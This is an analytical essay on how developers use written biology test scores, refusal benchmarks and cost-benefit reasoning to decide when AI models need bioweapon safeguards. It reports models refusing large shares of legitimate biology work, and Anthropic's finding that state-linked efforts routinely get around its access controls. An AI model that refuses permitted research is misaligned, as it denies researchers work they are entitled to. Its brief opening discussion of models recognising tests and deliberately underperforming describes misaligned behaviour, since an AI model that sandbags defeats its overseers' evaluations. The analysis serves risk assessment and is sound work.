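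A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. SecureBio says this is an increasingly relevant source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively solved. Giving a model more attempts and better tools helps against careless testing, but not necessarily against deliberate underperformance.

Even occasional failures of this kind greatly weaken the argument. In the invented example, only 2% of dangerous models scored low, so a low score reduced the developer's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 0.7%. If poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance made 20% of dangerous models score low, and nothing else changed, the same score would reduce the estimate only from 10% to about 7%.

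Most tests also measure how often a single answer is right, but a real user can ask again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of giving a workable design, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is 88%. The user still has to recognise the workable design, and a laboratory can help with that. Active Site's participants could send up to four samples of each DNA product for sequencing each day, and received the results within 24 hours. A model that is usually wrong can be quite useful to someone who gets such quick feedback. The c in the inequality should therefore be the chance of getting good advice over a whole project.

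Graders can also make a score too low. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, a computer check of the DNA sequences passed 142 submissions, but an AI judge then failed 34 of them, most often because the plan gave no clear way to build the product from the materials supplied. The paper acknowledges that some failures reflect incomplete documentation rather than faulty biology, so a user might have succeeded with some of those 34.

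Some errors raise scores instead. If a test's answers have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than understanding of the subject. This can cause a false alarm, but it doesn't make a low score less reassuring. If anything, a low score is more reassuring when the model may have seen the answers.

#### When tests of the same model disagree

When a model does well on one test and poorly on another, what a developer should conclude depends on why the results differ. If the tests measure separate skills and a user needs all of them, the lowest score is an upper bound on the user's chance of getting what they need. For example, if a model scores 80% on troubleshooting and 5% on designing DNA, a beginner who needs both, and can get neither elsewhere, has at most a 5% chance.

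But if both tests are imperfect measures of the same skill, the low score may result from a problem with the test. The model might have refused many questions, or the rubric might have left out a valid method. A developer trying to rule out danger should then give more weight to the higher score. Averaging the two would be wrong in either case, because 42.5% is neither the score for the weakest necessary skill nor the best evidence of what the model can do.

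### Too low for ability and too high for the bench

It may seem contradictory that written scores understate what a model can do, and yet that models with impressive scores gave novices so little help in the Active Site trial. Both can be true because they compare the score with different things. Let a be the model's best ability at a necessary skill. Weak elicitation makes the measured score s lower than a. The uplift u is also no greater than a, because users need more than good advice to succeed:

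s ≤ a and u ≤ a

Neither inequality determines whether s is greater or smaller than u. For example, the same model could give these results with two groups of users:

| | Written score | Best ability | Uplift at the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 40% | 70% | 10 percentage points |
| Skilled users | 40% | 70% | 60 percentage points |

The score understates the model's ability by 30 points in both rows, but it overstates the uplift for beginners and understates it for skilled users. A written score is therefore an upper bound on uplift only if testers have drawn out close to the model's best performance. Otherwise, a developer could treat 40% as the upper bound when the uplift is 20 points higher.

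In explaining their result, Hong and colleagues consider both that written tests may overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices and that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. METR adds that other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so even a well-run trial can miss the help those tools later provide.

A developer that wants to rule out danger should worry most about scores that understate a model's ability. Scores that overstate a model's effect on actual lab work matter more to a developer that wants to show the model is dangerous. They threaten safety less, since a wrong reassurance could do far more harm than a false alarm.

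### What saturated tests can still show

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests of eight AI developers in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg concluded that low scores on such tests were a good sign that a model added little risk, but that high scores were "highly ambiguous".

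They considered VCT much more relevant than LAB-Bench or a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, because it is difficult and focuses on practical virology. A model that beats experts on VCT therefore leaves less reason for doubt than one that beats them on a textbook quiz.

Ho and Berg then asked whether the tests answered the sceptics' strongest objections. One is that biological work requires muscle memory and hands-on practice. Ho and Berg think people somewhat overstate this obstacle, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above others. Another is that a person needs an expensive, well-equipped laboratory and has to obtain it unnoticed, though many people already have access to one. These objections are reasons why a model with a high score might be harmless, but they don't provide the reassurance that a low score would have.

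Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified, because Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that danger. This position is reasonable, but it rests on the scores and also on a judgment that acting unnecessarily is better than failing to act when action is needed.

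The analysis also found a possible flaw in one threshold. In Anthropic's written trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon, the internet group scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Ho and Berg note that this could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic's report did not give the range. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have reached the threshold, so a result below it would have provided no reassurance.

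At that time, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they ran such tests. An inability argument requires a low score, so a missing score cannot support one.

Leading models now beat the experts and no longer get low scores, except in narrower areas such as writing complete cloning plans. A developer that showed users could not get around such a weakness could use it to rule out a particular danger.

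Expert performance is not an ideal cut-off. A model might give dangerous help to a beginner long before it matches a specialist. The baseline can also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that their experts' results on SecureBio's robot and coding tasks varied considerably, probably because of differences in motivation, biological judgment and programming skill. They think earlier feedback might have raised the experts' scores, and they note disagreement about who counts as an expert. If a better-prepared group had scored twice as high, a model scoring just below that group would look reassuring even though its ability had not changed.

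### Righetti's case for harder tests

Righetti warned in Planned Obsolescence that models might match experts on every existing test of dangerous abilities as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action. His forecast has largely proved correct for written biology tests. He proposed that researchers work backward from a test that would convince people a model was dangerous, instead of making tests gradually harder.

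His hypothetical gold standard is a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors and half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab, and would have to find a protocol, buy equipment and learn the practical skills on their own. Anyone who succeeded would win a large payment. Experts could supervise for safety, and a trusted team could handle the most sensitive steps separately.

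The Active Site trial put part of this into practice, but it supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A trial closer to Righetti's design would give sceptics fewer reasons to dismiss a positive result, though people would still have to agree on what result is alarming. Righetti asks whether the threshold should be a success rate of 5% or 50%, and recommends deciding before the trial.

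A harder test is better at showing danger but can be worse at ruling it out. Suppose 60% of dangerous models and only 2% of harmless ones would pass a very demanding test. If the probability of danger again starts at 10%, a pass raises it to about 77%, but a fail lowers it only to about 4%, compared with 0.7% for a low score on the easy test. Participants may fail a demanding trial because they gave up, ran out of time or used the model badly, even if a more determined person would have succeeded. Developers therefore need both kinds of test, and replacing all the easy ones would be a mistake while some models still fail them.

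SecureBio defends written tests partly on these grounds. It ranks evidence in four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests run on a computer, laboratory trials with people, and actual incidents. SecureBio compares written tests to experiments on cells in drug research, which are cheaper than trials in patients and better than reasoning alone.

SecureBio also points out that people can read a trial as showing no risk when its design could not have detected one. Active Site's core sequence, which almost nobody finished, comes close to this problem. A low written score from a well-elicited model may therefore be more reassuring than a bench trial that finds no clear effect. This defence of written scores is persuasive for models that score low, but it helps little with a leading model that has passed the tests.

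### Conditions for a valid bound

A low score limits the uplift from a model only if these conditions hold for the users the developer is worried about:

- Every route the model could help with requires the tested skill, and the users neither have it nor can get it elsewhere.
- The questions are a fair sample of the problems those users would bring, including photographs, vague descriptions and follow-up questions.
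- Testers have come close to the model's best performance, with useful tools, further training where users could do it, many attempts and no refusals, and have looked for deliberate underperformance.
- The score is below the level at which help becomes dangerous, with a margin for chance.
- Nobody has since improved the model or the tools around it enough to change the result.

The margin for chance is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model solves two of 100 suitable problems even after many attempts at each. With 95% confidence, it could solve no more than about 6% of such problems, so a developer that considers an uplift of five percentage points dangerous could not rule it out. If the model had solved none of the 100, the limit would be about 3%, and the developer could rule it out. Poor elicitation could easily cause a larger error than either margin, and asking more questions would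 not reduce it.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses an open-weight coding model from Meta that had a low score, 17.7%, on BioLP-bench, the test of finding errors in protocols. Three other open models scored between 12.5% and 25.0%. The report concludes that Meta's model performs on a par with or below similarly capable open models.

This comparison supports the claim that releasing the model adds little to what people can already download, but it does not show that any of the four models is harmless. To show that from the 17.7% score, Meta would have to establish that the score was close to the best the model could achieve, even with further training by users, and that finding about one error in six could not help anyone who might misuse the model. Comparisons with existing models can also become less reassuring over time. If each new model scores only slightly higher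 than the last, no single release will look like a large change, even after the models have passed the level at which their help becomes dangerous.

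## The costs of missed dangers and false alarms

A developer unsure whether its model is dangerous has to weigh the harm of missing a danger against the harm of a false alarm. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast because sleeping through a fire would be far worse, but they may take out the battery if it goes off every morning.

### A rule for a single trigger

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false alarm. If the developer leaves the model without safeguards, its expected loss is pM. If it applies them, the expected loss is (1 − p)F. It should therefore act when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

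p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act only when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the developer should act at any probability of danger above 1%. In general, the developer should act when M/F, the ratio of the two harms, is greater than the odds against danger, (1 − p)/p.

For example, suppose a developer thinks that 2% of new models like its own are dangerous (the prior probability), and that a written test flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. These figures are invented, because nobody has run enough bench trials to measure them. Out of 1,000 models, the test would give these results:

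| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Safe | 392 | 588 | 980 |
| Total | 411 | 589 | 1,000 |

When a model is flagged, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 2% to about 4.6% (19 out of 411), so even a flagged model is probably safe. When a model isn't flagged, the probability falls to about 0.17% (1 out of 589).

The score therefore changes the decision only if a missed danger costs between about 21 and 588 times as much as a false alarm. Below that range, the developer should not act even after a flag. Above it, the developer should apply safeguards whatever the score, and the test is a waste of money. The total costs for 1,000 models show the same thing, counting each false alarm as 1:

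| Cost of one missed danger | Never act | Follow the score | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 402 | 980 |
| 49 | 980 | 441 | 980 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 492 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,392 | 980 |

The test is most useful when a missed danger is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, because a developer without the test would then have no reason to prefer acting to not acting.

The range also moves with the prior:

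| Prior | After a flag | Without a flag | Cost ratios at which the score matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.47% | 0.017% | 210 to 5,988 |
| 2% | 4.6% | 0.17% | 21 to 588 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.92% | 4 to 108 |

Suppose three people agree that a missed danger is 150 times as bad as a false alarm, but before seeing a model's score, they put the probability that it is dangerous at 0.2%, 2% and 10%. The person at 0.2% won't add safeguards even if the score flags the model, and the person at 10% will add them even if it doesn't. The score changes the decision only for the person at 2%. Much of the argument about whether written tests are good enough may therefore be about these prior probabilities.

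A developer that worries more about missed dangers can lower the score at which the test flags a model. Suppose a lower cut-off caught 99% of dangerous models but flagged 60% of safe ones. It would be the better choice if a missed danger were more than 245 times as bad as a false alarm, and it would remain useful up to a ratio of 1,960. But a saturated test provides very little information. If it flags every dangerous model and 95% of safe ones, a flag raises the probability of danger only from 2% to 2.1%.

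### Safeguards that only partly work

So far the rule assumes that safeguards remove the whole danger, and that applying them to a dangerous model costs nothing. Neither is true. Let H be the harm an unprotected dangerous model would do, e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and c their cost to legitimate users, who bear it whether or not the model is dangerous. Acting is then worthwhile when

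p × e × H > c

In the worked example, weaker safeguards push the whole range upward:

| Share of harm prevented | Values of H/c at which the score matters |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22 to 589 |
| 50% | 43 to 1,178 |
| 10% | 216 to 5,890 |

The limits in the top row are one higher than before because the safeguards now burden legitimate users even when the model is dangerous.

Nobody knows e, but refusal tests give some idea of how much safeguards vary. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, gave 52 models 398 prompts that they judged a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused 5.6%. Most models answered every prompt in one of the high-risk themes. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, used a harder test of 46 tasks that resembled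 ordinary research but concealed a hazard. They ran ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, which refused between 1% and 62% of the tasks.

A refusal rate is not the same as e. Blocking one essential step might defeat a whole project, and blocking nine questions out of ten might achieve nothing if the tenth answer was the essential one. A refused user can also turn to a more permissive model. Marshall and colleagues note that their test records whether a model gave the requested information, not whether that information was accurate or usable. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, so safeguards on a leading model can at least withhold help that no other model could give. How much harm they prevent depends on the size of that lead, which may shrink within months.

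### What a missed danger would cost

Most of the dangerous models left without safeguards would probably never contribute to an epidemic. The expected harm from a missed danger is therefore the increase in the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the estimates closest to those required to apply the rule. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimates were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a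 written troubleshooting test. That ability now looks much less hypothetical, since GPT-5.5 has outscored every individual expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

If each epidemic kills 100,000 people, an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic means 1,200 expected deaths a year. If safeguards on one model would prevent the whole increase, and each death avoided is worth $10 million, a missed danger costs $12 billion a year. A false alarm costs $100 million a year if 50,000 researchers each lose $2,000 worth of work. Under these assumptions, a missed danger costs 120 times as much as a false alarm, so the developer in the worked example should follow the score.

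Small changes in these assumptions overturn the answer:

| Increase in yearly risk from one model | Deaths in the epidemic | Cost ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 percentage points | 100,000 | 12 | Never act |
| 1.2 percentage points | 100,000 | 120 | Follow the score |
| 1.2 percentage points | 10 million | 12,000 | Always act |

The top row may be more realistic than the middle one for a model only slightly better than its rivals, because the experts estimated the effect of language models in general. But a pandemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. A developer that has a cost ratio in mind should be able to say which of these assumptions it makes.

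The median forecast may also be the wrong number to use, because expected cost depends on the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that dangerous models add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk and a 10% chance that they add 10 points. The median increase is 0.1 points, but the average is 1.09. When opinions differ this widely, the forecasts of a pessimistic minority can account for most of the expected harm, so it matters a great deal whether they are right.

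Forecasts of this kind are uncertain. The median expert thought a set of new abilities would multiply the risk by five, whereas the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only double it. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the Active Site results and one another's answers, which might reflect better information or just conformity.

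It is hard to estimate the size of the risk from actual cases. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent or transmissible, which some scientists do for legitimate reasons. Anthropic did not conclude that Claude was about to enable an attack, but it did conclude that dual-use research efforts linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls, which is a reason to think e is well below 100%.

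### What a false alarm would cost

Under the rule, a false alarm means judging a whole model dangerous when it is not. Refusing a harmless question is a smaller mistake, and it can happen even when the model is dangerous. Refusal rates therefore help to estimate c, the burden on users once safeguards are triggered, whether or not the trigger was right.

#### Refusals of legitimate work

Marshall and colleagues also wrote 144 prompts that models should answer, many of them deliberately close to the boundary with dangerous material. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, both from 2025, answered between 95% and 98%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the strictest models' unnecessary refusals were of prompts near the boundary, so they would have affected a virologist much more than a student with an ordinary biology question.

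A more recent model refused far more acceptable prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the same kind of prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, when it still refused about 99% of hazardous prompts. Refusals of acceptable prompts thus fell from about 63% to 43% with almost no loss of protection, at least on this test.

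Agents doing research tasks run into refusals more often than people asking single questions. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations on 61 tasks from published research, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across the combinations.

| Test | Acceptable requests refused | Hazardous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues, 52 models | Under 2% for most, 24% for the strictest | 6% to 96% |
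| SecureBio, Claude Opus 5.5 | 63%, then 43% | About 99% |
| Wintermute and colleagues, 16 combinations | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |

Most of the combinations refused the published research more often than the concealed hazards. If the two kinds of task were equally common, a refusal from such a system would be evidence that the task was harmless. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words and the routine ones often contained them. Wintermute and colleagues also say that a model may sometimes be right to refuse one of their routine tasks. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a strict filter is accurate.

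Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, make the same point with 141 protein-design prompts, in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. The 19 models tested refused between under 1% and about 95% of these prompts. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by Youden's J, the share of risky prompts it refused minus the share of benign ones it refused. Grok 4.20 had the best score (0.787) but the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting risky prompts.

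Youden's J gives the two error rates equal weight. With a 2% prior probability that a model is dangerous, this is right only if a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The written test in the worked example flagged 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, so its J is 0.55. If a missed danger were 300 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower cut-off, which flagged 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, would be better, even though its J is only 0.39.

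#### Work that stops or moves elsewhere

A single refusal can keep a researcher from finishing a whole task. If an agent needs 20 steps and a filter has an independent 5% chance of blocking each one, the agent will finish only 36% of the time. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to check every fact in his review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused, and he went back to checking the facts himself. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a company that took part in Wintermute and colleagues' study, describing his daily experience with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

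These accounts show that false alarms harm legitimate users, but not how much, and annoyed users are more likely to write about their experience. Some users also have good alternatives. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method for analysing patient samples. Two open-weight models gave answers that an expert graded at 85%, better than the 75% he gave Claude Opus 5, so the refusal hardly hindered the researcher. But somebody with bad intentions could use the same models, so their availability reduces the benefit of safeguards as well as the harm from false alarms.

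A developer can also reduce the harm from false alarms by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad safeguards. The user then loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which is small for a simple question and large for a hard one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards for all topics combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. An average like that can be low even if a small group is blocked very often. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions and the filter blocked every one of those sessions, that would add only one percentage point to the total.

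Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the blocking of biology requests became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote its filter's rules and cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

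#### Delay and lost research

Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back until it had better filters, which it says would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A delay affects every user, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about viruses. Broad filters that block only biology can therefore do less harm overall than a delay, even though they greatly hinder biologists.

Lost research could be the greatest harm. Anthropic says that its own protein designers completed parts of drug design about ten times faster with Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a promising candidate is still far from being an approved drug. But if access to such a model brought forward by one month a medicine that saves 1,000 lives a year, a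 false alarm that blocked that access would lead to about 83 deaths. In the worked example, a flag would then justify acting only if a missed danger would cause at least 1,700 expected deaths, which is more than the 1,200 a year implied by the median expert's forecast.

#### Loss of trust in warnings

In the worked example, 392 of the 411 flags (about 95%) are false alarms. If people grew tired of false alarms and heeded only half of all flags, the developer would miss 10.5 dangerous models per 1,000 on average, instead of one. False alarms can therefore lead to more missed dangers later.

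The refusal studies do not measure this loss of trust, and it would be hard to measure because people rarely find out that a flagged model was safe. They see only that no disaster followed, which would also be true if the model was dangerous and the safeguards worked. People could therefore lose trust in warnings even if every one had been correct. A developer can slow this by saying what probability a flag implies. After ten flags and no disaster, "about one in 20" will still be believable, but "dangerous" may not be.

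### The dispute over asymmetry

SecureBio sees a "catastrophic asymmetry" between the two mistakes, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly flagging a safe one. It also argues that waiting for better evidence carries a risk that critics rarely consider. Even an actual attack might not provide that evidence, since SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI, and investigators would find it hard to prove that the model had made the difference. It concludes that people will have to accept more uncertainty than they do in drug approval, where the harm from a missed danger is limited.

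Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, but a developer also needs to know how much worse. In the worked example, even if a missed danger is 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, that is not enough to justify acting on a flag. A ratio of 10,000 undermines SecureBio's own argument that low scores can help to rule danger out, because the higher the ratio, the more sensitive a test must be for a low score to be reassuring. At that ratio, a test that flags 40% of safe models would have to catch more than 99.7% of dangerous ones. Probably no current written test is that sensitive, given the problems with elicitation that SecureBio describes.

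In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The one that reported clear potential for uplift had no internet-only comparison group. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better information to success in the later stages of an attack, such as laboratory work. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps from intention to harm and paying more attention to AI models built specifically for biology. They objected to policies that rely on or mandate assessments without theoretical validity or methodological rigor.

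Their objection has merit because rules based on a poor test burden legitimate users and can draw effort away from better protections. It also points to a weakness in the worked example, which simply assumes that the test catches 95% of dangerous models. If the test instead flagged 60% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, a flag would raise the probability of danger only from 2% to 2.4%. The score would then change the decision only if a missed danger were between about 41 and 61 times as bad as a false alarm.

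A model may still need safeguards when the test is poor. Whatever this test shows, the developer should act if the ratio is above 61 and should not act if it is below 41. When the evidence is immature, the decision depends on the prior and on how bad each kind of error would be. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is good advice about what to believe, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do, since a 4.6% chance of danger is far from proof and can still be enough to justify a filter.

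The evidence Peppin and colleagues used has also aged. It covered models up to OpenAI's o1, and small studies without a significant result could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Later studies found large benefits on written tasks, and Anthropic now says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. But the Active Site trial did not close the gap they complained about between written tasks and laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues also said that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, so their disagreement with SecureBio is narrower than it first appears. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) combined the two views. They said that uplift is hard to measure rigorously, but many were confident that meaningful risk reduction is possible today.

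### Whether extreme stakes would justify any restriction

The rule is useful only if the loss from a missed danger is treated as finite, even when the danger might kill millions. If the loss were infinite, any probability above zero would justify almost any safeguard. A developer would have to block all of biology on every model, and by the same reasoning a government would have to close university libraries.

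One approach is to require each added restriction to prevent enough harm to justify the burden it adds. Suppose a narrow filter prevents 80% of the harm from a dangerous model and imposes one unit of burden on legitimate users. Blocking every biology question would prevent another 10% and add 20 units of burden. For a flagged model with a 4.6% chance of being dangerous, the filter is worthwhile if the potential harm exceeds 27 units, but extending it to a complete block is worthwhile only above about 4,300. A potential harm of 1,000 units would therefore justify the filter but not the block. Less burdensome options, such as a temporary filter, can be justified when the potential harm is even lower.

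Restrictions can also lead to deaths. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. If a developer counts remote chances that its model will cause a catastrophe, it should also count remote chances that the model would have helped to stop one, including a natural pandemic. The rule gives no answer if the developer treats both losses as infinite, so the developer has to use finite estimates, however rough.

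The objection does hold when someone can choose both the probability and the harm freely, because they can then justify any policy. Forecasts are also least reliable for very small probabilities of very large harms. A developer can guard against this by publishing its estimates, and the result that would change its decision, before it sees the score. If it believes that a missed danger is more than 588 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise accepts the figures in the worked example, no score would change its decision. It should then give the stakes, not the written test, as its reason for acting.

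## How developers use written scores to trigger safeguards

Developers seldom publish a probability that a model is dangerous or an estimate of how harmful each kind of mistake would be. They usually describe a dangerous ability and then use tests to judge whether a model has it. These descriptions nearly always concern what people could do in the real world, but most of the tests are written.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) applies two questions from journal clubs to AI tests: what did the experiment measure, and which claims does that support? Batalis gives the example of a model that finds errors added to published protocols. Finding them is not direct evidence that the model can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. The two abilities may overlap, but a developer that treats them as the same is making an inference.

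### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline and includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, vetting for users who need an exemption, and payments to people who report ways around the classifiers. It also includes more than 100 security controls, mainly to protect the model's weights.

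In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the rule for moving from one level to the other. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Otherwise, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

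Anthropic ran automated tests first. It would fully assess a model only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full assessment. A model met this standard if its gain on automated tests was equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute (a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods), or if six months of improvements in getting the best from models had accumulated. If neither applied, no further testing was necessary. Anthropic could therefore end an assessment on the basis of a written score, but could not use one to establish that a model was dangerous.

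Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, stayed at ASL-2, but it had improved on some written tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next leading model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, so the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Some of the outside experts who tested Opus 4 also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved more modestly and stayed at ASL-2.

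Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes some of the numbers. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use Claude without its safeguards, and others could use only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the model | 42% ± 11% | 63% ± 13% |
| Score with the internet only | 25% | 25% |
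| Ratio | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Ratio that would indicate a need for ASL-3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Safeguards applied | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 even though its result was below the threshold. The threshold ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70% in the AI group. The margin of error for Opus 4's result, 50% to 76%, includes 70%, while Sonnet 4's ends at 53%. The internet group's score was also uncertain. If that group had scored 22%, Opus 4's 63% would have given a ratio of about 2.9, which is above the threshold. Anthropic did not present its decision as a calculation like this, but the figures are consistent with a rule that a result just below the threshold is not enough evidence of safety.

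The trial measured how graders rated written plans. It supports the claim that Opus 4 helped people write much better plans than they could with the internet alone. It doesn't show that the plans would have worked, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. The evidence was still good enough for the decision, which didn't require a calibrated score. The decision assumed only that low scores can help rule out danger, and that Anthropic could no longer rely on low scores for Opus 4.

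### A precaution that became a reference point

When Anthropic announced the decision, it said it would keep studying Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. In February 2026 it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and later models, but by then it required ASL-3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's.

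The February report is also the original source for Anthropic's practice of classifying models mainly by automated tests. The company wrote that it compares models' capabilities on these tests and reserves the more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier that might need only ASL-2. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had no planning trial of its own, and the report gives the result for Opus 4 instead.

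The weaker models are worth studying more closely because a trial is most useful when its result could change the decision. Anthropic was going to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4.6 anyway. For a model slightly weaker than Opus 4, a trial could show that ASL-2 was enough and spare legitimate users some unnecessary refusals.

The automated results separated the two groups of models fairly well. For each test, Anthropic listed either the model named at the head of the group or another that had scored higher:

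| Test | Reference line | ASL-2 models | ASL-3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.22 (experts) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Four LAB-Bench tests | Human baseline | Below it on all four | Above it on all four |

In the long tasks, an AI agent has to design a whole process, including laboratory protocols. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, which was 0.04 below the threshold. The expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) no longer separates ASL-2 models from ASL-3 models, because even the ASL-2 models exceed it. Anthropic reports VCT scores only to follow the trend. If it had used the expert average as a trigger, every model in the table would have needed ASL-3 safeguards.

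This way of classifying models assumes that scores rank them roughly by how much they help users, so a model that scores higher than Opus 4 helps at least as much. This assumption is much easier to defend than a claim about how many users would succeed. If Opus 4's help is dangerous, it makes sense to apply safeguards to its more capable successors. But Anthropic never established that it is, so comparing other models with Opus 4 cannot show whether any of them is dangerous. The policy can still be right if missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm.

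If a company runs uplift trials only on its weaker models, it learns little about how high written scores relate to what people can do, even though it will have to interpret high scores when it considers the next threshold.

### The policy now in force

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

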